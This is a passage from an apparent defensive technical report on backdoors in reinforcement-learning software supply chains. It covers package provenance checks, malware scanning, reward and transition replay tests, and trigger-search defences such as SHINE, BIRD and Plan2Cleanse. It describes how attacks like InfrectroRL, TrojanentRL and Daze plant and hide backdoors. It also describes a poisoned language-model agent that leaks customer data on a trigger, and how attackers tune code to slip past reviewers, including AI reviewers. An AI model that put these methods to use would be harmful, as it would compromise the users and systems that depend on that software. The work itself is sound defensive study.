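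`weights_only` still covers only part of the file. A Stable-Baselines3 zip also holds the agent's settings as text. The library pickles any setting that is too complicated for plain text, stores the result as a string, and unpickles it when it loads the agent. `weights_only` does not apply to these strings. Since version 2.3.0, anyone who fetches an agent through the library's Hugging Face tool has had to set an option named `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` because, according to the changelog, loading a pickle is not safe. This warns users but doesn't protect them, since everyone who wants the agent has to agree.

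Milanov considers scanners and restricted pickle loaders ineffective against a determined attacker. This criticism would also apply to `weights_only`, which is a restricted loader. He recommends using models from trusted organisations and formats such as SafeTensors, which store arrays of numbers and contain no executable code.

No format of this kind can tell an honest weight from an altered one.

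| What the attacker puts in the checkpoint | Ordinary pickle | Weights-only format |
|---|---|---|
| Code that steals passwords | Runs on loading | Does not run |
| Code that alters the policy in memory | Runs on loading | Does not run |
| Weights altered beforehand | Load normally | Load normally |

A policy altered with InfrectroRL has the same layers and array sizes as the original, and the loader accepts a bias of −14.5 like any other number. With this format, however, the attacker has to put the altered weights in the file, where a comparison with the original, or a signature from the original publisher, can expose them.

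### Whether further training removes the backdoor

People often download a policy to train it further, for instance on their own robot. This changes the weights, which might weaken or remove a backdoor. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that a small amount of further training on clean data significantly weakened backdoors in a range of image classifiers, even when the defender did not know how the attacker had poisoned them. SCAB's backdoor also weakened under further training, though most of it remained.

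Those backdoors came from poisoned training, which spreads the response over weights that also produce the model's normal behaviour. InfrectroRL's path is separate from the rest of the network, which should make it much harder to remove. Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient. On a clean frame, the toy switch receives a total of, say, −1 and outputs 0. Raising one of its weights from 5 to 5.01 would leave the total negative and the output at 0. The loss would not change, so the gradient is zero and the optimiser does not update the weight. The later neurons on the path receive only zeros from the switch, so the connections that carry the signal also stay unchanged.

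Cao and colleagues claim to have proved, under what they call mild assumptions, that fine-tuning cannot remove their classifier backdoor. InfrectroRL has not been directly tested against ordinary further training, although it survived the BIRD and SHINE defences. Further training could still weaken the backdoor if the optimiser uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever its gradient. In the toy example, halving every number on the path would cut the boost to the target action from 50 to about 3, but the target action would still win, by 4.1 to 0.9. Training could also remove the backdoor if something very like the trigger appeared in the new environment and the target action reduced the agent's reward, but the attacker will have chosen a trigger that makes this unlikely.

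*Malice in Agentland* provides the most direct evidence on further training with RL, though its agent is a language model. The agent handles requests from an online shop's customers by calling software tools. The experimenters first trained it on 4,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, a customer's record contained a privacy notice with particular wording, and the agent responded by sending the customer's data to an outside server. They then trained the agent on 200 clean tasks with GRPO, an RL method that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. The agent was rewarded only for completing the tasks.

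| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass through the tasks | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent clearly improved at its task, but the backdoor hardly changed. A user who checked only the task scores would have seen the improvement and missed the backdoor.

The paper attributes this to a reward that depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data. That is probably only part of the reason. The trigger never appeared during the RL stage, so even a reward that penalized leaks would have had few or none to penalize. The same would be true of an RL policy for a game or a robot, since a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot include it in the training. If the trigger did appear, the type of task would matter. Leaking data didn't lower the shop agent's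 reward, but a Breakout agent that moves the wrong way loses the ball, so training would discourage the response.

The experiment also differs from retraining a downloaded control policy. Its backdoor came from poisoned examples rather than edited weights. The agent trained for only three passes through 200 tasks, while a robot policy may train for millions of steps in a new environment, with larger changes to its weights. And the agent started from a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, so RL had to adjust it only a little. The result shows that a backdoor can survive successful RL training, but not how long one would last in a small network under heavy retraining.

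The same paper tested further training without RL on clean examples. On the tool-use tasks, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on up to 5,000 clean examples, although only 70 of those came from the benchmark's own airline tasks and the rest were general tool-use exercises. On a web-browsing benchmark, the experimenters removed every poisoned example from the original data and trained the agent further on the rest, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Both agents had started with unusually strong backdoors. Poisoned examples had made up half of the earlier training data in one case and a quarter in the other, although 2.5% was enough for a 97% success rate on tool use.

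Retraining from random weights with clean software would remove the backdoor, but it would also discard the training that made the policy worth downloading.

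## Checking where a package came from and what is in it

Retraining with clean software removes a backdoor, but the user first has to identify which software is clean. Hashes, signatures and provenance show where a file came from. To find out what is in the file, the user can compare it with the public source, scan it for malware or read the code.

The user can do all of this before running the package, but even downloading it needs some care, because pip may run a source distribution's build script just to read its metadata. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, collected thousands of releases from PyPI with the option `--only-binary=:all:`, which limits pip to wheels. Pip can save wheels without running them.

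### Pinned hashes

The easiest check is a pinned hash. The user lists the exact version and hash of every package in a requirements file. pip computes the hash of each file it downloads and won't install any that don't match. A match proves that the file has the same bytes as the one whose hash somebody recorded. Pinning works for compiled simulators as well as Python code, and it doesn't require the publisher's cooperation. For example, a user who had pinned the hash of PyTorch's own torchtriton could not have installed the fake version from PyPI by accident.

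A package can match its recorded hash and still contain malware if the malware was there when the hash was recorded. Anyone who upgraded LiteLLM during the attack and recorded the hash of version 1.82.8 would have pinned the malware.

### Signatures and attestations

Maintainers could once sign their PyPI packages with PGP, an old and widely used signing system. A valid signature proved that the holder of a certain key had signed the file, but not where it was built, and users had to find out for themselves whose key it was. PyPI has since dropped PGP in favour of attestations. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, which helped PyPI develop them, lists their advantages as ease of use, stronger cryptography, provenance information and verification by PyPI itself.

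Attestations build on trusted publishing:

1. The maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a short-lived token that proves the workflow's identity, and PyPI accepts the upload on that basis.
3. The workflow uses the same kind of token to get a short-lived signing certificate from Sigstore, a free signing service. It then signs a statement that contains the file's hash.
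4. PyPI checks the statement and publishes it next to the file.

The maintainer has no long-lived key to lose. According to Sigstore, a project that uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub Action produces attestations by default. Anyone can retrieve them from PyPI and see the repository, commit and workflow they list.

Most PyPI packages still don't use trusted publishing. PyPI (2025) reports that over 50,000 projects used it by the end of 2025, which is about 8% of the nearly 640,000 packages that *CHASE* (2026) counts on PyPI. Many of the others are probably dormant, so the share of uploads is a better guide to what a user will encounter. PyPI reports that trusted publishing accounted for more than 20% of uploads in 2025, so nearly four in five files were uploaded some other way.

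A missing attestation is weak evidence against an unfamiliar package. It is much stronger evidence when earlier releases had one, because a thief who uploads directly to PyPI with a stolen token cannot produce an attestation from the project's workflow. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* makes this point about a project whose attackers did upload directly. `pylock.toml` is a standard file that lists pinned packages and can also record their attestations. If the project had used attestations, users with such a file would have noticed that something had changed.

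A valid attestation proves that a particular workflow published the file, but not that the workflow or the source was clean, as the first malicious Ultralytics releases showed. The attestation may also name a different commit from the one that went into the package. Dietrich and White found this in freezegun, a testing library. The attestation for version 1.5.2 pointed to the commit that had triggered the release, but a later commit had changed the version number, so a tool that rebuilt the package from the attested commit produced version 1.5.1.

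SLSA provenance is a fuller record of the same kind that includes the build's inputs and the service that ran the build. At SLSA's highest build level, the package's own build steps cannot access the key that signs the record. This makes provenance harder to forge, but it does not protect against source tampering.

### Signed models

A publisher can sign a checkpoint in much the same way. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including its settings and any code, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. If somebody then edits the weights as InfrectroRL does, the hashes no longer match.

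The user still has to know who should have signed the model, because an impostor can validly sign an altered policy with their own identity. A signature also doesn't show how the publisher trained the policy. A provenance record could identify the training code, but the user couldn't confirm the record by rerunning that code, because a second run would not reproduce the weights.

### Comparing a release with its source

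A user who doesn't want to rely on the publisher's word can compare the release with the public source. For a pure Python package, the procedure is roughly this:

1. Unpack the wheel, which is an ordinary zip archive.
2. Find the repository and the commit that belongs to the release, usually from a tag.
3. Match each file in the wheel with a file in the repository and compare their hashes.
4. Where the hashes differ, remove comments and formatting and compare again.
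5. Build a new wheel from the commit and compare it with the published one.
6. Explain every difference that remains.

The fifth step can run arbitrary code from the package's build script, so it belongs in a container or on a machine that holds no passwords.

Vu, Massacci and colleagues (2021) automated the first part of this procedure in *LastPyMile*. They found tags unreliable because projects move between repositories, so their tool reads every commit on every branch and collects the hash of each file and the text of each line. It then reports "phantoms", which are files or lines in the PyPI package that never appeared in the repository.

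The tool checked 93,252 artefacts from 2,438 popular packages. About 65% differed from the repository in some way, but only 5.8% differed in their Python files. Many of these differences were harmless. Build tools often write a version number or a date into files such as `__init__.py` and `setup.py`. A user who rejected every artefact that differed would lose most of them, but reading only the changed Python files would be manageable.

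Vu and colleagues point out that their tool reports added lines but not deleted ones. If an attacker removed the line that clips rewards, the tool would list the file as changed but show no suspicious line in it. The tool also accepts any line that has ever been in the repository. An attacker who can write to the repository could put the malicious lines on a forgotten branch first, and the tool would then not report them in the package.

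### How many packages can be rebuilt

Rebuilding is a stricter test than matching files, and it often fails. Dietrich and White took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,400 popular packages, excluded those with compiled parts, and tried to rebuild the remaining 10,449 releases with two tools, Oracle's macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. The work took about 24 days on one computer. The percentages below are shares of all 10,449 releases.

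| Result | macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68%) | 5,908 (57%) |
| Source matched the published Python files | 5,960 (57%) | 5,541 (53%) |
| Wheel identical to the published one, byte for byte | 1,092 (10%) | 1,131 (11%) |
| Source matched and wheel equivalent | 3,588 (34%) | 4,374 (42%) |

Macaron most often failed because it couldn't identify the source repository. OSS Rebuild often found no suitable wheel to compare with, couldn't identify the commit, or finished the build without producing the expected file. Both tools also failed when build dependencies were missing. Both failed on LiteLLM, which attackers had compromised only weeks earlier. OSS Rebuild did not support the build tool used for version 1.83.13, and macaron could not get a dependency it needed to build a test version of 1.84.0.

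When a build succeeded, small details usually kept the bytes from matching. A wheel records the name and version of the program that built it, so building with a newer version gives a different file. `RECORD`, the wheel's list of file hashes, also changes whenever any other file does.

Dietrich and White wrote daleq4py, a tool that separates such details from real changes. It turns each wheel into a list of facts, such as "this file has this hash", and applies rules that discard harmless differences. The rules ignore comments, line endings, the licence's location and the version of a known build program. If the remaining lists are identical, the tool treats the wheels as equivalent. Where the source had matched, it treated 60% of macaron's rebuilds and 79% of OSS Rebuild's as equivalent.

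Each new rule could in principle hide an attack. Dietrich and White argue that their rules discard nothing that affects how a package behaves, but they rely on careful review rather than a machine-checked proof. A changed reward would still show up after the rules were applied, because it alters the program and not just its layout.

Even with this tool, well over half of the releases had no confirmed match. Popular packages are rarely malicious, so nearly all of these failures must be innocent. A failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence of tampering. But if a rebuild succeeds, that is strong evidence that nobody tampered with the package after the source was public.

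In July 2025, Google announced OSS Rebuild, a public service that rebuilds packages so that users don't always have to do it themselves. According to the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), Google works out a likely build procedure for a package, rebuilds it, and removes unstable details such as the archive's compression before comparing the result with the published package. If the two match, Google publishes the procedure and the outcome as SLSA provenance. According to Slashdot's *Google Launches OSS Rebuild*, the service had covered thousands of packages without any work by their publishers. Among other attacks, it can expose code that is in a package but missing from the public repository.

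Google issues OSS Rebuild's attestations, so someone who steals a maintainer's password cannot forge them. But according to the project, it currently rebuilds only the most popular packages in each registry, so a small environment wrapper with a few hundred users may well have no attestation.

### Compiled simulators and GPU extensions

Of the 12,180 releases in Dietrich and White's collection, 1,731 contained compiled parts, and neither tool builds such packages. This is a serious gap for RL users, because PyTorch and simulators such as MuJoCo are mostly compiled code.

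To reproduce the published bytes of a compiled package, a user needs the publisher's exact compiler version and optimisation settings, which the publisher may not have recorded. Each operating system also has a separate wheel, and often each version of Python does too. GPU extensions add a second compiler, usually Nvidia's, and the package may contain separate machine code for several generations of graphics processor. Some of these packages also include Nvidia libraries whose source isn't public, so users can't rebuild those libraries to check them.

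A tool can compare two copies of a pure Python program by discarding comments and formatting and checking whether the rest is the same. No equally simple check exists for machine code. Two compilers may order the same calculation differently, so a person comparing their output will find thousands of meaningless differences. Among these, a few altered instructions that replace the robot's action after a trigger would be hard to spot.

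A user can still compare the Python files in a compiled wheel, which often include the wrappers and the reward code, with those in the public repository. For the simulator itself, building from that repository may be easier than proving that the downloaded copy has not been altered. This avoids tampering during packaging, but not tampering with the source. The build should use the repository rather than a release archive, because the line that activated the XZ backdoor was only in the archive.

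### What malware scanners look for

Scanners examine a package for signs of ordinary malware. Static scanners search the code for text patterns or particular function calls without running it. Typical signs are internet connections, commands that start other programs, access to passwords, and deliberately unreadable code. Dynamic scanners run the package in an isolated environment and record what it does.

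Malicious packages are hard to spot because legitimate ones do many of the same things. Vu and colleagues give the example of `b64decode`, a function that turns encoded text back into data. One malicious package used it to hide the address of the attacker's server, while the popular library urllib3 uses it to read security certificates.

Vu and colleagues ran two scanners on three genuine packages and three malicious imitations. On the complete genuine packages, the scanners raised 3,249 and 2,665 false alerts. When the researchers limited the scans to phantom lines, the false alerts fell to zero, and each scanner still raised between 2 and 20 alerts on every imitation. The result is encouraging but comes from only six packages. The researchers had also added rules to one scanner to find the malicious lines in known attacks of this type.

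False alarms are still a problem. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites false alarm rates of 15% to 30% for existing tools on PyPI, and over 4,000 false alerts a week. It also lists newer detectors with accuracies of 96% and 98%. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a trial that covered 91,949 packages in 37 days, or about 2,500 a day. At that rate, a scanner with 96% accuracy would still make about 100 mistakes a day, and most would be false alarms because PyPI receives far more harmless packages than malicious ones.

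The trial used a detector tuned to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised two false alarms. In a similar test, *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 new packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Most of the false alarms were harmless demonstration packages that opened network connections or started other programs.

These trials show how many alarms were correct, but not how many malicious packages the scanners missed, because nobody checked the tens of thousands of packages that raised no alarm. Some malicious packages certainly get through, and *CHASE* mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

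A changed reward calculation like the one in TrojanentRL's buffer has none of the signs that scanners look for, such as contacting a server, starting a program, reading a password or hiding its code. A static scanner would find only a comparison and an assignment, which are common throughout any RL library. A dynamic scanner that imports the package might detect nothing, because the code acts only during training and only on samples that contain the trigger. A rule that flags code for changing rewards would also flag legitimate wrappers.

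### Whether reviewers notice planted code

The remaining check is to read the code, and Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. Their backdoor was a small addition to the code that defines a model for images and text. When the input contained a trigger, the added code pushed the model's internal calculations towards the attacker's goal. The addition made up about 1% to 1.5% of the file and matched the style of the code around it.

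Fourteen machine learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, reviewed a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. For the first 15 minutes, they knew nothing about a backdoor and had to choose the version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL file and ten chose the backdoored BLIP file, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features, and nobody raised a security concern.

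The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would work and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, but nobody found the one in BLIP, and several people marked harmless code as suspicious.

Five minutes is not long, and Briglia and colleagues say that the group was too small to estimate a detection rate. In other ways, the test was easier than a real review. The participants had only four files to check, while someone reviewing an RL library has to find the right file among hundreds. The participants also had a clean version of each altered file, and an automatic comparison would have shown the added lines in seconds.

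Reward code might be easier or harder to review than these models. A line that stores +1 for one particular action looks odd in a general-purpose buffer. But a malicious contributor could present it as reward scaling, or spread the logic over several functions so that no single line looks wrong.

Language models can read far more code than people can, and *CHASE* uses language-model agents to analyse malicious PyPI packages. But those packages contain ordinary malware, so the model can look for theft or deception. To find a falsified reward, it would have to work out what the reward should be. The attacker can also test the altered code on the same model beforehand and rewrite it until the model no longer flags it.

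### One change by two routes

Suppose version 2.4 of a pure Python RL library has 60 Python files, and one of them, `buffers.py`, contains four malicious lines. When the corner pixel of a frame is white, these lines store a reward of +1 for moving left and −1 for any other action.

In the first case, a thief with a stolen upload token added the lines to the wheel. The user unpacks it and compares it with the tag for version 2.4. The other 59 files match, but `buffers.py` still differs after the user removes comments and formatting. A wheel rebuilt from the tag differs from the published one in three files. `WHEEL` lists a newer version of the build program, which is harmless, and `RECORD` differs because other files do. The difference in `buffers.py` has no such explanation, and the comparison shows the four lines the thief added.

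In the second case, a contributor submitted the same four lines to the public repository as a correction to reward scaling, and a maintainer accepted them. The project's usual workflow built, signed and uploaded the wheel, and every file in it matches the tagged source.

| Check | Lines added to the wheel | Lines added to the public source |
|---|---|---|
| Hash pinned from version 2.4 | Passes | Passes |
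| PyPI attestation | Missing | Valid |
| Comparison with the tagged source | `buffers.py` differs | All files match |
| Independent rebuild | `buffers.py` differs | Equivalent |
| Malware scan | No alert | No alert |
| Comparison with version 2.3 | Shows the four lines | Shows the four lines |

If the thief had taken over the build workflow instead of stealing a token, the attestation in the first case would also be valid, but the rebuild would still expose the change.

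Only the last check shows the malicious lines in both cases, and it needs neither a repository nor a build. It requires an earlier release that the user has reason to trust. It shows every change between the two versions, so somebody has to read them all and recognise the malicious ones.

### An order for a small team

A team of a few developers cannot rebuild and review everything it installs. It should start with the checks that take the least effort and cover the most packages, and reserve manual review for the code that handles training data.

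1. **Pin every version and hash.** This takes minutes, works for compiled packages and stops unplanned upgrades. It also makes the later checks worthwhile, because every training machine will then install the same file that the team examined.
2. **Wait a few days before adopting a new release.** According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI closed 66% of malware reports in 2025 within four hours and 92% within a day. The delay lets others discover ordinary malware first. It does little against a falsified reward that nobody reports, and urgent security fixes may have to be an exception.
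3. **Look up the attestation and any result from OSS Rebuild.** Both take seconds. The team should stop if a package that used to have attestations suddenly has none, or if the repository or workflow has changed without an announcement.
4. **Compare the Python files of the training packages with their source.** The RL library, the wrappers and the reward code come first, since they handle every sample. If a file differs, a rebuild can show whether the build process explains it. A malware scan of the added lines costs little extra, but a clean result says nothing about rewards.
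5. **Read what has changed in those packages since the last trusted release.** This is slow, and the reviewers may miss something. It comes before any further work on provenance because it is the only step here that can catch malicious code in the public source.
6. **Build the simulator from its repository.** This takes the most effort and is worth it mainly for agents that will control machines or money. The team should read the changes first, or it may carefully build the attacker's code.

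A team that downloads a policy should insist on a weights-only format and check the file's hash or signature against the original publisher's. The weights have no source code to compare them with, so any further check has to examine how the policy behaves.

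## Testing training runs and trained policies for a backdoor

If the malicious code is in the public source, a package can match that source, have a valid attestation and still plant a backdoor. The user can then check only what the software does. During training, the user can compare the samples the library learns from with those the environment produced. After training, the user can test only the policy.

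### Comparing rewards during training

TrojanentRL falsifies rewards between the simulator and the learning algorithm, so rewards recorded at the simulator should differ from those in the algorithm's buffer. To check, the user wraps the environment in their own small recorder, which logs every observation, action and reward. Each time the buffer fills, a script copies its contents and compares them with the log.

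Software without a backdoor can also change rewards. Many programs that train on Atari games clip every reward to −1, 0 or +1. Others normalise rewards by dividing them by a running estimate of their spread, and Stable-Baselines3 adds a value estimate when a time limit ends an episode. The user has to apply the same steps to the recorded rewards before comparing them. Normalisation, unlike clipping, depends on all earlier rewards, so the user should recompute the running estimate from the record instead of reading it from the suspect library.

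A short calculation shows how many samples the user needs to compare. At Vyas and colleagues' usual poisoning rate of 0.025%, one sample in 4,000 is false. If every sample has the same independent chance of being false, the first false one should turn up after 4,000 samples on average. The chance of finding at least one among $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00025)^n$$

which reaches 99% at about 18,400 samples, or nine full buffers of 2,048.

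Real malicious code need not satisfy the independence assumption. It could wait ten million steps before falsifying anything, and a user who checked only the start of the run would miss it. But there is little reason to check so few samples, because the rewards from an 80-million-step run take up only 320 megabytes at four bytes each. Even a random 1% of them would include about 200 false ones.

The copy of the buffer is the weak point because the user's script gets it from the malicious buffer, which can return the true rewards to the script while giving false ones to the learning algorithm. The malicious code could also replace the comparison function, since the script runs in the same process. Running the recorder in a separate process protects the record but doesn't prevent the buffer from returning a misleading copy.

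The user could check the weights instead. A trusted program on another machine would repeat an update from the same starting weights, using the recorded samples, and compare the result with the library's new weights. If the library had trained on anything else, the weights would differ. This would also expose an extra term in the loss function, which would not show up in the buffer.

The trusted program would need to know the order in which the library shuffled the samples, and rounding differences between processors would prevent an exact match. It would also have to repeat many updates, because when one sample in 4,000 is false, about 60% of full buffers contain no false samples. This method follows from how the algorithm works, but the attack papers do not test it.

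### Replaying transitions in another simulator

Daze, the malicious simulator that punishes an agent with random actions, does not change the rewards, so comparing rewards cannot detect it. The user has to check how the simulator moves from one state to the next. They load a recorded state into a trusted simulator, apply the agent's action and compare the result with the next recorded state. Testing one step at a time keeps small differences from adding up.

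A replay test has to use the actions that the agent chose, because replaying actions from the malicious simulator's log would find nothing. Testing whether the robot could have moved as it did would also find nothing, since Daze leaves the physics unchanged and every movement it produces is possible.

Daze interferes far more often than TrojanentRL. In the robot tasks, the trigger appears in 1% of steps, so replaying about 460 steps gives a 99% chance of including a triggered one. In the Atari tasks, where the rate is 0.3%, the same chance requires about 1,530 steps. These figures again assume that the steps are independent.

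Recognising a triggered step is harder than finding one, because two physics engines rarely compute exactly the same result when a foot hits the floor, and even two versions of one engine may differ. The user also has to reproduce or switch off any deliberate randomness. The recorded state must include everything the simulator needs to continue, such as velocities, not just the picture the agent saw. Someone who downloaded a simulator because nothing else modelled their robot may have no second one to compare it with.

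Neither rewards nor transitions would reveal SCAB, whose downloaded opponent makes only legal moves and lets the agent earn genuine rewards.

### Training with a second library

The user could also train the same agent with an independent library and compare the scores. This assumes that implementations without backdoors produce similar agents when they use the same algorithm, but *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't.

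One study tested PPO from five libraries on 56 Atari games, training five agents per library and game with the same settings. Agents trained with Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat a professional human tester's score in half of their trials, compared with less than 15% for those trained with RLlib and Tianshou.

Even the three better libraries differed significantly in nine games. Chance would produce about three such results in 56 tests, but some of the differences are much too large to be due to chance. The table shows the average scores for four of the nine games.

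| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, same episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 |

Hundal and colleagues read the source code to find out why. Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two libraries, and giving it the same limit removed the difference in three games, including Atlantis. Two further discrepancies, in how the libraries limit and average gradients, had no noticeable effect. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained, which suggests that tracing a difference in scores to a few malicious lines would be hard. The choice of library can also change a study's findings. When the researchers repeated an older study of another algorithm, DDPG, with a different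 library, two of the three conclusions they tested no longer held.

A difference in scores between two libraries is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Small differences are also expensive to measure. Rathbun and colleagues' clean agents averaged 17,322 points on Q\*bert. Suppose that the standard deviation between training runs is 1,773, about a tenth of the average, and that the user wants to detect a drop of 5%, or 866 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs with each library is

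$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{1773}{866}\right)^2 \approx 66$$

An Atari agent took 2.4 hours to train on Kiourti and colleagues' machine, so 132 runs would take about 13 days. A larger drop in score is easier to detect. TrojanentRL lowered the Seaquest agent's score by about a quarter, which a handful of runs would probably reveal.

No number of runs will expose a backdoor that leaves clean performance intact. Daze's backdoored agents even outscored the clean ones on Q\*bert. Extra runs would also make the test more sensitive to benign differences between libraries.

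Comparing individual components makes more sense. The user can give two rollout buffers the same 20,000 samples and compare the advantages they compute, which requires no training and involves little randomness. Components without a backdoor can also differ. For example, Hundal and colleagues found that Stable-Baselines3 fills gaps in its stack of recent frames by repeating a frame, while Google's Dopamine library uses zeros. Someone reading the code can explain that difference, but would struggle to explain why one sample in 4,000 has the wrong reward. If the malicious buffer reacts only to a trigger, the test samples must contain it.

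The user could also deploy the agent from the second library. It would not have a backdoor from the first library's buffer, although both libraries may import the same PyTorch and simulator.

### Searching a trained policy for its trigger

Someone who downloads a finished policy has no training run to check. Several defences try to find the trigger before the policy is used by searching for inputs that make it fail. Others monitor the policy while it runs, including those described in *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026).

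| Defence | Method | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| SHINE | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy | The weights, and episodes that may contain the trigger |
| BIRD | Reconstructs the trigger and fine-tunes the policy | The weights, the value network and clean data |
| PolicyCleanse | Trains an opponent to find trigger moves | The environment and its rewards, plus the weights for a repair |
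| Plan2Cleanse | Searches for trigger moves or patches | A simulator and its rewards |
| Subspace sanitisation | Removes unusual parts of each observation | Clean observations |
| Activation monitoring | Looks for unusual activity in the neurons | The weights and clean data |
| BehaviorGuard | Looks for unusual action probabilities | Those probabilities, and records of clean play |
| PolicyGuard | Looks for unusual pairs of observation and action | A clean environment |

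Trying every possible trigger works only for the simplest ones. An 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 pixels. A user could turn each pixel white, one at a time, in a few hundred frames and see whether the policy suddenly favours one action. This might well find a single-pixel trigger like TrojanentRL's. But there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose nine pixels, even ignoring their brightness.

SHINE and BIRD narrow the search by working backwards from the policy's behaviour. Both did well against TrojDRL. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Breakout, the trigger reduced the agent's average score from 445 to 33. BIRD raised it to 404 in about 1.3 hours, and SHINE raised it to 571 in 6.75 hours. But against an attack that keeps its false rewards within the normal range, BIRD recovered only 64% of the lost performance and SHINE 72%. Chen and colleagues also could not reproduce SHINE's published performance,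 although they used the official code and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author.

Both defences failed against InfrectroRL, which writes a path for the trigger directly into a finished policy's weights. Vyas and colleagues report these average returns after each defence had treated the policy:

| Defence | Attack | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | TrojDRL | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
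| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | TrojDRL | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the InfrectroRL agent still lost almost every point. The defences may have helped slightly on Space Invaders. A normal agent scores about 600 in that game, and the trigger cut returns by 73% without a defence, which would leave about 160.

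Vyas and colleagues don't report whether the defences failed to find the trigger or found it and failed to remove it. The design of the attack could cause either problem. Fine-tuning on clean frames barely changes the backdoor path. The path may also defeat a search that starts with a guess at the trigger and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction affects the policy most. For example, the toy switch from the checkpoint example, with three weights of 5 and a bias of −14.5, outputs zero whether its pixels are at 0.5 or 0.6. Brightening the pixels doesn't change the output until they are almost pure white, so until then the search has no direction to follow.

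Guo and Huang found a similar weakness in PolicyCleanse and in Neural Cleanse, an image-classifier defence. Both defences search by optimisation and did little better than chance against what the researchers call hard-coded attacks.

InfrectroRL may be easier to find in the weights. Its switch has a weight of exactly zero for every pixel outside the trigger, and ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so a short script could list the neurons that have many of them. This is an inference from the published method. The script would catch only careless attackers, because others could use tiny random numbers instead of zeros. It would also flag some harmless networks, since some honest publishers set weights to zero to make a network smaller.

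Another approach, universal Trojan signatures, trains a classifier on a collection of clean and backdoored agents. Vyas and colleagues consider it impractical because of the training it requires. They refer to benchmarks from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection, but give no figures. The collection would also need to include backdoors similar to the one the user is trying to detect.

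### Finding triggers made of moves

In competitive games, the trigger can be a series of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, searches for such triggers by training an opponent to make the suspect agent do badly. This opponent moves for 10 steps against human-like robots, or 40 against ant-like ones, then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the agent's rewards. The lower the agent's rewards, the more the opponent earns. An agent without a backdoor should easily beat a motionless opponent, so an agent that does badly during those 50 steps has probably just seen its trigger.

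The method correctly classified 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. It needs several attempts because the result depends on the random starting position. For the ant-like robots, the search found a trigger from as few as 11.6% of starting positions. At that rate, a user would need 38 attempts for a 99% chance of finding a trigger, if the attempts are independent.

PolicyCleanse assumes that the backdoor makes the agent fail badly and soon, so it might miss SCAB, which can teach an agent to freeze for only four steps. An earlier version of the paper, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), concedes that the method is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it, but argues that adapting would make their backdoors weaker and easier to notice.

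Chen and colleagues' Plan2Cleanse replaces the trained opponent with a tree search. The search tries sequences of moves in a simulator and extends those that hurt the agent most. The table shows how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Ant-like robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
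| Mobile network, backdoor that rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

On the ant-like robot, PolicyCleanse was barely better than random moves. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents, which matters as much as its success rate, because any agent plays badly in some situations and a search could mistake this for a backdoor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can still miss rare triggers.

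Plan2Cleanse can also protect an agent during play. When the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger, it simulates several responses and replaces the agent's action with the best one. This raised the human-like robot's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, above the clean agent's 47.0%. But each replacement takes about 2,000 simulated steps. On the ant-like robot, retraining with PolicyCleanse also gave a higher win rate, 40.3% against 31.3% for Plan2Cleanse.

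### Triggers that no search can find

Better search methods cannot solve the problem completely. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that an attacker can give a classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by trying inputs and observing the outputs. The construction uses a digital signature:

1. The attacker creates a secret key for signing and a public key for checking signatures.
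2. The attacker adds a check to the model. It reads part of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a signature and tests whether this is valid for the rest of the input.
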